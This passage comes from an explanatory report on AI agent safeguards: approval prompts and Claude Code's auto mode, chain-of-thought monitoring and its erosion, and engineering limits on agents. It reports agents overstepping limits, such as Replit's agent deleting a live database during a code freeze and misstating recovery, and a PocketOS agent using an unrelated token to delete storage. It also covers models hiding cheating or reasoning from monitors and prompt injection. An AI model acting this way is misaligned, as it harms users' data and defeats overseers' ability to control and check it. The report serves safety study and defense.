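In Yan's experiment, people did much better than 13.6 percent under different conditions. The 113 participants, who did not work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of this overreach. Their prompts were few and written in plain language, and many had something wrong in them. A developer using Claude Code may see dozens of technical prompts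 in a row with nothing wrong in any of them.

But Yan's results are less encouraging about combining the two kinds of check. In a second group, a model approved eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. Although these participants had fewer prompts, they blocked only 53.9 percent of the overreaching actions. Some of the actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and people may have wanted them done. Still, passing doubtful actions to a person doesn't ensure that the person will refuse them.

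A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and they chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules, which put the decision off until the prompt appeared. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. (Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomized.)

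### Real sessions and outside tests

Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of flagged sessions in auto mode.

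This avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but flagged sessions are not a random sample, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged each kind. If it flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, the flagged sessions would include 63 serious cases per 100,000 manual sessions and 72 per 100,000 auto mode sessions, so manual sessions would look safer. Users also had to choose auto mode at the time, and those who did may have worked on different projects from those who kept the prompts. The gap is encouraging, but it can't show how much harm auto mode prevented.

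Two outside firms tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7 percent of these attacks, down from 12 percent. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret until the retest, so the improvement did not come only from fixing known examples.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even with every check turned off, so auto mode could prevent almost no additional attacks. The results for OpenAI's coding agent are better evidence that an automated reviewer can help. Attacks on that agent succeeded 19 percent of the time when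 it had full access and about 6 percent of the time when its automatic review was on.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), academic researchers who had no part in developing the product, found a less favorable result. In *Shall We Approve?*, they ran 682 tasks in which a legitimate request could lead to harm. With auto mode, 14.8 percent of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7 percent with no approval at all. They used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, and ran the no-approval version in a different harness, so this is not a test of auto mode as Anthropic sells it. It does suggest that the idea works less well with other models. They also point out that a checker that reads only a command cannot see what the program it starts will do. When they first ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and let the reviewer see the effects, harm within Claude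 Code fell to 10 percent.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people to approve actions "is clearly not going to result in safe behavior" and that auto mode is the better solution, but he points out that auto mode still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. He describes one kind of attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would limit the damage whether or not auto mode's classifier notices the attack.

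### What developers say they do

In two studies from the autumn of 2026, researchers asked developers how they handle approval prompts. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and about 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent that they skim them, and 21 percent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

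About 77 percent of these developers said they look more closely when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. If they do as they say, prompts for the most dangerous actions should get more attention than average. However, the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. They were different people in a different setting, but the contrast is a reason to be wary of what developers report about their own care.

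Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants. Some tools use a user's past approvals to grant permanent permissions. If she approved requests because she was tired or had a deadline, the tool would turn those lapses into permissions too.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about code review and action approval. The two need separate attention because an agent can delete data or expose a password while it works and still produce good code. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61 percent) often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the other developers, 67 percent did so, but the difference was not statistically significant.

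The 61 percent figure may be less worrying than it sounds. It counts every developer who often waved through at least one of seven types of action, which can be reasonable when a request is familiar and low-risk. The shares for single types ranged from 21 percent, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36 percent, for using the internet or connected services.

More worryingly, the developers with the most at stake were not more careful. Those who gave their agents more freedom tended to approve actions with less scrutiny and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.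 Developers of systems whose failure could injure someone or disrupt operations also reported less scrutiny for six of the seven types of action. The survey can't show what caused these patterns, and it relies on volunteers describing their own habits. But it gives little reason to hope that warning developers about the dangers alone would make them read the prompts.

Only 20 percent of these developers kept or checked a log of what their agents did. Most of the others would have struggled to find out later what they had approved.

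### Who gains and who loses

Whether auto mode makes users safer depends on how they handled approval prompts before. The quarter of sessions that began with the prompts off had no check on most actions, so even an imperfect classifier clearly makes them safer. It probably also helps people who clicked through the prompts. If users in the other three-quarters of sessions had stopped dangerous commands at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, only about 10 percent of dangerous commands would have been stopped across all sessions. The approval prompts had therefore lost most of their value well before Anthropic removed them from the default settings. The Therac-20's interlocks, by contrast, were still stopping dangerous beams when AECL left them off the next machine.

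The size of the gain depends on what users do with it. In the tester study, the share of dangerous commands that got through fell from 86 percent to 11 percent, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before the same number succeeded. Attempts will probably increase somewhat, because auto mode lets agents work overnight, when the old prompts would have left them waiting. Users who feel protected may also connect agents to more systems, a form of risk compensation. *The AI Safety Paradox* argues that as models improve, each agent may be less likely to go wrong but can do more damage if it does, because it is more capable and has more access.

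The classifier also makes mistakes that an attentive user would not. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, it had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action, whereas a person answering a prompt knows what she agreed to. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the classifier can also lose an instruction such as "don't push" (don't upload this code) if compaction removes the message that contained it, and advises users who need a firm guarantee to set a rule that blocks the action.

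If a shared classifier consistently misses a certain kind of risky action, that affects everyone who relies on it, whereas individual users overlook different things on different days. In Claude Code, the classifier is normally another Claude model, so it may also share some of the agent's misjudgments, as an AI code reviewer may.

Careful users have the most to lose, especially if they work on systems where one bad command could be disastrous. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users can do this without going back to approving everything if they require prompts only for a short list of actions, such as changes to a customer database. They would probably read a few prompts a week more closely than hundreds a day, although nobody has tested this with developers working in their own code.

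## Written reasoning that humans can read

An approval prompt shows what an agent is about to do, but not why. People can often find out why by reading the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers or acts. Nobody could read all of this text, so developers use a second model to monitor it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that monitoring the reasoning can catch cheating on coding tasks far more effectively than monitoring the agent's actions and outputs alone.

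Models write out their reasoning because it helps them solve hard problems, and they need that help because of a limit in how they work. The practice did not begin as a way for people to supervise them.

### Why hard problems need writing

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer writes one token at a time, choosing each one by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and across to later tokens, but not back down. To build on a result from the top layer, the model has to write it as a token and read it back in at the bottom.

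This limits only the steps that must happen in order because each needs the result of the one before. A transformer can do a huge number of operations at the same time. For example, it could add 1,000 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on.

Suppose a toy model can do two such steps for each token it writes, and every number is a single token. It has to start with 7, multiply by 3, subtract 4, multiply by 2, add 5, divide by 3 and add 8. It can't do all six steps at once, so it writes:

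17, 39, 21

The model uses the 17 and the 39 as working memory. They also let a reader check the work, since 7 × 3 − 4 is 17 and 17 × 2 + 5 is 39. If the second number were 29, the reader would know where the mistake was. A model that could do six steps per token would be a better calculator, but it would write only 21, leaving the reader no intermediate results to check.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this limit for real models. They count the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the chain is at most

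11,322 + 20 × log<sub>2</sub> *T*

operations long, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20. The true figure may be lower, because there may be a shorter way to do the same computation.

Models write out their reasoning because of the limit. People can understand that reasoning because models first learn by predicting human writing, and because the later training that teaches them to reason mostly rewards the final answer rather than the text. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) treats this as lucky.

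Written reasoning therefore began as an incidental safeguard, like the old limit on mailbox storage, but its developers noticed it much sooner. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company saw its potential while developing its first reasoning models. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first such product, from users, mainly to avoid later pressure to make the text look good, but also to stop competitors from training on it.

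### Three ways to lose the record

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, called this record "a new and fragile opportunity". It distinguishes models that have to write out their reasoning to do a task from models that merely tend to. The tendency is useful for catching misbehavior, but it could disappear in the next model. The need to write is more dependable, though a capability gain can remove it too.

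The simplest such gain is a better model of the same kind. If it has more layers, or makes better use of the ones it has, it can do more work per token, as in the toy example. This can happen without anyone deciding to give up the written record.

Developers can also design a model to reason in internal numbers instead of text. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes an early example called Coconut, which fed the output of the last layer back into the first without turning it into a token. Its creators built it on GPT-2, a small model, and in their tests it almost always did better than a version of GPT-2 that reasoned in text. A milder change is the "looped" transformer, which runs some layers more than once before it writes each token.

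Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a standard way to compare such designs. Redwood Research, where they work, gives a rough formula for the depth of an ordinary transformer:

layers × (4 log<sub>2</sub> *width* + log<sub>2</sub> *length* + 17)

The width is how many numbers each layer handles per token. An invented model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text length of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. The design then makes an enormous difference:

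| Design | Longest chain without readable text |
|---|---|
| Writes 1,000 reasoning steps as text | 8,600 |
| Runs all its layers twice per token | 17,200 |
| Takes 1,000 reasoning steps in internal numbers | 8,600,000 |

No open model that Redwood Research measured has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have mostly made models reason for longer by having them write more. This is good for supervision but expensive, so a design that needed less text would be attractive.

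A model with an unusual design can still be easy to monitor. DiffusionGemma drafts and revises a whole block of text at a time instead of writing token by token. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found it about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma model, although its developers suspect that it sometimes reasons in ways the text does not show. In these tests, DiffusionGemma wrote several blocks one after another, so much of its reasoning still passed through text.

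The third threat comes from training. Long reasoning costs money, so developers may penalize length, which could push models away from English toward something more compact. Training on the content of the reasoning is riskier, because a model may learn to change what it writes without changing how it behaves. This complicates the case for process supervision, which Ought recommended as a safe way to train models. Korbak and colleagues accept that rewarding good reasoning steps might make models reason more safely, but warn that it might also make the text a worse guide to how they reach decisions.

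### What models can now do without writing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with competition math problems that a model has to answer immediately. A model's "time horizon" is how long humans take to solve the problems it gets right half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives AISI's results for two models. GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, and its successor GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had one of 30.9 minutes, more than eight times as long.

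AISI had little time for the tests and warns that the new figure may be too high because some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data. Zvi Mowshowitz estimates in *Astra is hard to monitor* that Astra's general improvement would have justified a horizon of only five to nine minutes, so either this contamination or some other change must explain the rest. Outsiders can't easily find out which, since OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off. But OpenAI's own tests also showed a large increase in what Astra can do without reasoning in text.

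Earlier models had already begun to improve at reasoning without writing out their steps. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 percent of fairly easy competition problems right when it had to answer immediately, and 51 percent when meaningless text such as "1 2 3" came before the answer. Models released before 2024 gained nothing from such filler. The filler gives the model more places to do calculations in parallel, though it doesn't allow a longer chain of steps.

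There is also evidence that unwritten reasoning doesn't reach very far. *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined models' internal numbers for signs that they had planned their reasoning before writing it, and found that they planned only a short way ahead. The study dates from February, before Astra, and a model that plans one step at a time might still take quite large steps.

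### Scoring how much the text reveals

A time horizon shows whether a model could manage without text, not how much its text gives away when it does write. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations, with 24 test environments, to measure the second of these. In each one, a model does a task and a monitor tries to work out something about how it did it. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper, describe three kinds of test:

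- The researchers change the input, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to tell whether the hint influenced the answer.
- The model solves a math or physics problem that has only a few known solutions, and the monitor looks for one of them in the text.
- The model gets a coding task that it can pass only by cheating, and the monitor looks for the cheating.

The score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags 90 percent of real cases and clears 95 percent of innocent ones scores 0.86. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

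The tests with hints need an extra step, because nobody can tell whether a model would have given a particular answer anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out the calculation. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 70 percent of the time with the hint and 30 percent without it. The hint then caused at least

(0.70 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 57 percent

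of the hinted answers. A good monitor should flag at least that share. If it flags only 40 percent, it gets 0.40 / 0.57, or 0.70, for this half of the score. As its title indicates, that paper also found that training a model to reason more briefly need not make it harder to monitor.

OpenAI found that monitors did better when models wrote more. A monitor that saw only the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, did no lasting damage to monitoring in the two large runs that Guan and colleagues examined. Scores rose at first and then mostly held steady, apart from a dip in the middle of one run.

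The researchers also deliberately degraded models' written reasoning to check whether their tests would detect the change. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. It soon wrote far less, some of its reasoning shrank to single filler words such as "Weasel", and its score on the tests fell sharply. They penalized another model only for mentioning three particular topics, and it became harder to monitor in just one of the 13 evaluations, so a narrower set of tests could easily have missed the change.

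### A smaller model that writes more

Developers can reach the same level of ability with a large model that writes little reasoning or a smaller one that writes a lot. To compare the two, OpenAI trained a series of models, the largest with about 100 times as much initial training computation as the smallest. It then gave them all the same reasoning training and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort.

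Replacing a large model at low effort with a smaller one at higher effort usually made the reasoning much easier to monitor, but it slightly reduced ability and required more computing for each answer. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the pattern, so the size of the tax is uncertain. The comparison also ignored the extra time users would have to wait, and it covered only math, science and coding.

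The result is still useful because a developer can recover some of the record with existing methods. Questioning the model afterwards takes fewer resources. For example, OpenAI asked models whether they had used the hint and gave the monitor the reasoning behind their replies. This improved detection, especially when the model had written little the first time. Giving the monitor only the replies helped less.

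### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Astra's system card reports the first clear setback. Using the same kinds of tests, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less, or sometimes nothing. At medium effort, where its reasoning was much shorter than Sol's, Astra scored lower in almost every environment. A monitor that saw everything, including Astra's actions, also did worse overall than it had with Sol.

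When Astra did write at length, most of the gap closed, but it remained in two environments. In one, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the reasons it wrote appeared unrelated to that opinion. In the other, which consisted of impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol had more openly called it a way around the rules. AISI could generally follow Astra's reasoning but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases.

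The cause of the decline is disputed. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looping, which saves computing power but leaves some reasoning unwritten. Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in Mowshowitz). Tomek Korbak, by then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to the design or to direct training on the written reasoning. Pachocki's essay adds that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and that developers do have to supervise those messages.

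Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks greater depth may have contributed significantly. It also points out that even doubling depth through looping would equal years of growth at the usual pace, so a factor of two is less reassuring than it sounds. Mowshowitz suspects accidental training pressure as well. He adds that OpenAI's explanation would be the worst news, because a company can undo a design choice or a training mistake but won't want to undo a gain in intelligence.

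Other developers have begun to publish similar results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used OpenAI's public tests to compare Beam with another open model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at matched output lengths, so that neither gained just by writing more. Beam scored higher on a test with planted answers, but the margin of error was wide.

### Does the text show what drove the answer?

The health questions illustrate an old doubt about written reasoning, which is that a model can reach an answer for one reason and write down another. A reader who trusts the text will then be more confident than someone who had nothing to read. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn of a false sense of safety.

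Guan and colleagues reply that a monitor doesn't need a complete account of the model's thinking, only enough evidence to detect the behavior. That standard is fair, and written reasoning often meets it. Written reasoning falls short most often when the bad behavior takes little thought. In one set of tests, the model's tools were broken and it only had to pretend it had finished the job. Of the tests based on observable misbehavior, these were the only ones where the researchers found cases that the text truly did not reveal. OpenAI's monitors also scored very low on Scruples, which tests whether a model changes its judgments to please the user.

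*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct check, in which a model rates whether a person could follow the written reasoning and whether it contains everything they would need to reach the same answer. A low rating on the second question would suggest that important steps took place outside the written reasoning. A high rating is weaker evidence, because the written reasoning can be complete and still not be how the answer was reached.

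The main argument for the safeguard is that the worst harms would take long planning, and models still have to write to make long plans. The 2026 results give this some support. Astra's text became more informative as it got longer, its depth is apparently still limited, and half an hour of competition math is a small task compared with what agents now do in a session.

However, the boundary seems to be moving quickly. If the time horizon really did rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes, another proportional rise would take it to more than four hours. One pair of models is far too little to establish a trend, but it casts doubt on the earlier assumption that this ability would grow slowly.

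A model that has to write out its reasoning may still be able to leave out the incriminating part. Mowshowitz compares it to someone planning a revolution, who could keep train times and the price of eggs in a notebook that the secret police read. Korbak and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that the need to write guarantees that some of the reasoning appears in the text, but not that the harmful part does. The defense is therefore strongest when a harmful plan is too complicated to work out without writing, and much weaker when a long, legitimate job contains one short harmful decision.

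### What developers have promised to keep

OpenAI has made the most specific commitments. Korbak, Carroll and Baker describe its ongoing commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the reasoning of its leading models, which means not training the text to look a certain way. Elsewhere, OpenAI says more loosely that it aims to avoid "strong" pressure. It has promised to report monitoring scores in future system cards for as long as monitoring remains important to its safety strategy, and has added scores for several older models. For the wider industry, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends publishing such tests and, other things being equal, not training the reasoning to "look nice".

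In Astra's system card, OpenAI also says it will not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it does not specify the limit. It leaves itself free to replace written reasoning with other methods, such as monitoring a model's internal numbers. That may be sensible, but Pachocki still describes written reasoning as the company's "primary bet" for checking its models, while conceding that OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing".

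Companies can also break promises about training by accident. Mowshowitz cites an Anthropic risk report as evidence that the company unintentionally trained on its models' reasoning. Outsiders would find it hard to detect such a mistake or a change of design. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies report the depth of all their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and let independent experts verify the figures. Companies would also publish what evidence they would need before adopting a design that allows more unwritten reasoning. Verification might require only interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers, so a company would not have to reveal its design.

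Keeping the record has several drawbacks besides the monitorability tax. A developer may have to give up designs that save computing power, and OpenAI says running its monitors on all of Astra's work with tools also takes significant computing power. Hiding the reasoning from users protects it from pressure but makes outside checks harder. AISI had to rely on summaries for some of its work, and up to 80 percent of them were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

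Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argues that the risk is generally much lower if models keep reasoning in text that people can read, and that preserving this would justify considerable expense. But Korbak and colleagues think a developer might reasonably accept reasoning that is slightly harder to monitor if training on the reasoning itself made models dramatically safer.

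## How safety practice can keep up with capability

OpenAI built its tests before GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor, so it could show the decline. Most teams that lose a safeguard have no such measurement. They could do better in five ways: test a safeguard before removing it, enforce important rules outside the model, limit how many actions an agent takes unattended, tie stronger safeguards to capability thresholds, and deliberately bring back some scarcity by limiting computing power. An engineering team can do the first three by itself. Thresholds need a commitment from the whole company, and limits on computing power need governments or rival companies to agree.

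### Testing a safeguard before removing it

Developers who prune a harness usually ask whether the output is still good. To find out whether the system is still as safe, they could add four steps:

1. List every hazard the component limits, including hazards that nobody had in mind when they built it.
2. Search the logs for occasions when the component stopped something.
3. Plant each hazard in test jobs, and run the jobs with and without the component.
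4. Estimate how often the hazard arises in real work, and weigh the extra harm against the saving.

Suppose an agent updates customer records, and its harness pauses after every 50 records to check the work against the request. A new model completes just as many jobs without the checks, and dropping them would save $40,000 a year. The team lists three hazards: the agent may misread the request, overwrite a record that someone else has just changed, or follow instructions an attacker hid in a customer's message.

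To test the first hazard, the team plants a misreading in 400 jobs, for example by slipping a wrong column name into the agent's notes. It runs half of them with the checks and half without. The team handles 50,000 jobs a year, and its logs suggest that about one in 1,000 begins with a misreading:

| | With checks | Without checks |
|---|---|---|
| Test jobs with the planted mistake | 200 | 200 |
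| Jobs that ended with the mistake uncorrected | 4 | 50 |
| Share uncorrected | 2% | 25% |
| Expected accidents a year in real work | 1 | 12.5 |

If each accident costs $10,000, the extra accidents cost $115,000 a year, so the checks should stay. Dropping them could be justified if the new model detected most of the mistakes itself and only six of the 200 jobs went wrong without the checks. The best estimate of the extra harm would then be $5,000 a year. With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be $20,000, but that is only half the saving. The team would then test the other two hazards.

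The planting matters because ordinary jobs rarely go wrong. Even with the bad result in the table, removing the checks leads to an accident only about once in 4,000 jobs, so a trial of 400 ordinary jobs would have a 90 percent chance of showing no accident.

Replit, which hosts the apps its AI agent builds, offers customers something similar for changes to live data. Its documentation lists the changes that need care, such as removing a column that still contains data. Customers can try a change on a temporary, isolated copy of the live app before it affects real users. A team could also use such a copy to test removing a safeguard.

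The cost of testing depends mostly on how long the jobs run. Anthropic's music program cost $125, and 400 runs at that price would cost $50,000, so it makes sense to use short jobs and stop each one once the outcome is clear. The team also has to repeat the test when the model changes. The experiment with simulated science tasks suggests that such tests can detect protection that a quality score would miss, but it doesn't show that teams who test this way have fewer accidents.

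The test's bigger weakness is that it covers only the hazards on the list. AECL left programming errors out of its fault tree for the Therac-25, so a test based on that fault tree would not have covered them. A partial remedy is to keep the component running with the new model for a few months and investigate everything it catches, including apparent nuisances like the blown fuses in Chicago.

### Enforcing rules outside the model

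Even when a harness restores a rule after every compaction, the rule works only if the model follows it. Ordinary software can enforce some rules whether or not the model complies. It can limit the agent's permissions, keep the agent in an isolated environment, cap its spending, or make its actions reversible.

Replit relied too much on instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app with Replit's agent. He ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, including records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

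The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself, according to Fortune (2025). The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" deserves no more trust than its advice on recovery. Heise's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* reports that the app was only a demonstration, but its data was real and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

The agent could do this because Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live app, so any destructive command it ran while experimenting could affect live data. Lemkin had not known that the database was shared, and SaaStr admits that nobody there had considered the possibility.

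Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was unacceptable and "should never be possible". Within days he announced separate databases for development and live use, easier restoration, and a planning mode in which people could discuss changes with the agent without risking their code. Replit now works like this:

- The agent can change the development database but not the live one, which it can usually read through a read-only copy.
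- Changes to the structure of the live database take effect only when the customer publishes the app. Replit flags any that could remove data and asks for approval.
- Automatic checkpoints save the code, files, conversation and connected databases, as Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains.
- A customer who removes a live database by mistake has seven days to ask for it back.

The first of these would have prevented the deletion no matter how many warnings the agent ignored. But a customer can still approve a harmful change without reading it, and the agent can still write code that deletes live records once the customer publishes it. SaaStr also doubts that planning mode enforces a code freeze. And Replit took until June 2026 to shut down the last shared databases from an older system, which let a copied app and the original write to the same data.

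An accident at PocketOS, a car rental software startup, shows how a separation can fail. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent searched the code, found an access token in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete a storage volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* adds that the cloud provider, Railway, allowed the same command to delete the backups.

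The PocketOS outage lasted 30 hours. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", but according to one report in the AI Incident Database, the incident ended happily thanks to Railway's help. Either way, PocketOS had the kind of separate environment that Replit lacked, and the separation failed because the agent could reach a powerful token. Isolation therefore has to cover passwords and tokens as well as data, and no permission that allows deleting the data should also allow deleting the backups.

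Spending caps need similar care. Chen's agents sometimes broke a written $100 spending limit after compaction, which they could not have done if the payment system had refused purchases over $100. But a limit on each purchase doesn't limit the total, since 200 purchases of $99 come to almost $20,000. With a cap of $500 a day, an agent left unchecked for two weeks can waste at most $7,000.

Making an agent's actions reversible reduces the loss from each error but doesn't change the error rate. If a team notices nine out of ten mistaken deletions within a seven-day recovery period, it cuts permanent losses by 90 percent. A recovery period doesn't help if the agent pays a thief or leaks a password. Delaying the agent's emails can also give the team time to catch mistakes, though it makes the agent slower.

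These measures have drawbacks. An agent that cannot change live data can't repair it overnight, and someone has to set up and maintain the permissions. People in a hurry may also grant broader access than a job needs. Still, of the five methods, enforcement outside the model has the best evidence for rules that software can check, because weak and strong agents did equally well when code blocked invalid bookings. It is less useful for a rule such as "don't annoy the customers", which no permission system can express.

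### Calculating how many unattended actions to allow

Permissions decide what an agent may do, but the total harm also depends on how often it does it. The harm formula from code review can be turned around to set a limit. If a team can tolerate harm *H* in a year, each action fails with probability *p*, and a failure costs *L* on average, the number of unattended actions it can allow is

*N* = *H* / (*p* × *L*)

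A team that can tolerate $50,000 of harm a year and loses $5,000 per failure can accept ten failures a year. If one in 1,000 actions fails, it can allow 10,000 unattended actions a year. Any more have to wait until a person can supervise them, a safer agent is available, or each failure costs less.

The team has to measure *p*, and a clean test does not prove that it is zero. After *n* independent actions without a failure, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible failure rate, with 95 percent confidence, at about 3/*n*. The allowance then grows in proportion to the evidence:

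| Test actions without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Unattended actions allowed a year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 |

The same calculation works for Claude Code's auto mode, if we assume that an agent attempts one dangerous command in every 10,000 actions and that the user will accept one accident a year. Auto mode missed 11 percent of the planted commands in Anthropic's study, which would allow about 91,000 actions a year, or roughly 300 jobs of 300 actions each. It missed 17 percent of the real overreaching actions in the March test, which would allow about 196 jobs. A miss rate of 30 percent, the top of the plausible range for that test, would allow only 111. The user might therefore start with about 100 jobs a year and raise the limit as evidence comes in.

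A new model or harness should start again with a small quota, unless the team has good reason to think the old test results still apply. The harness should also enforce the quota, because a quota written only in the agent's context could be lost when that context is compacted.

The method breaks down for disasters that a team can't afford even once. The chance of at least one failure in *N* actions is

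1 − e<sup>−*Np*</sup>

Small risks add up when they are repeated. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), a hazard of 1 percent a month comes to about 11 percent over a year. Suppose a company accepts a 1 percent chance a year of a failure that would destroy it. To allow 100,000 unattended actions a year, it needs a failure rate of about one in ten million per action. Showing this by testing alone would take some 30 million actions without a failure, or 300 years of work at that pace. Because no practical amount of testing can justify that many unattended actions, the company needs a barrier that makes the disaster impossible or survivable.

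Failures may also happen together. If thousands of agents run the same model, one flaw can affect all of them on the same day. This doesn't change the expected number of failures, but a team that can handle ten spread over a year may not survive ten at once. A daily limit helps, as does giving some of the work to a different model.

The drawback of an exposure limit is easy to see, because agents sit idle when the quota runs out. Its benefit depends on estimates that may be poor, especially of the loss per failure. The arithmetic is sound, but its value in practice is untested because none of the developers in the earlier cases published a limit of this kind.

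### Rules that take effect at a capability threshold

Exposure limits suit frequent, modest failures, but AI developers' safety policies mostly address rare and enormous ones, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. These policies use if-then rules, which require the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability.

A rule that sets in advance which safeguard a danger will require commits the company before it knows how inconvenient that safeguard will be. The rule also applies the safeguard when the danger arrives, rather than years later, as happened with full tests of emergency core cooling in nuclear reactors.

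Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined a series of "AI Safety Levels", each requiring stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model. If Anthropic could not put the required protections in place in time, it would pause development and deployment. The policy described the second and third levels in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined, because Anthropic did not yet know what protections they would need.

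In February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with pushing it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and said it had switched on the third level of protection in May 2025 at reasonable cost. It also said other companies had copied the approach. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 of them now have similar frameworks, which have also been a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

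Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change:

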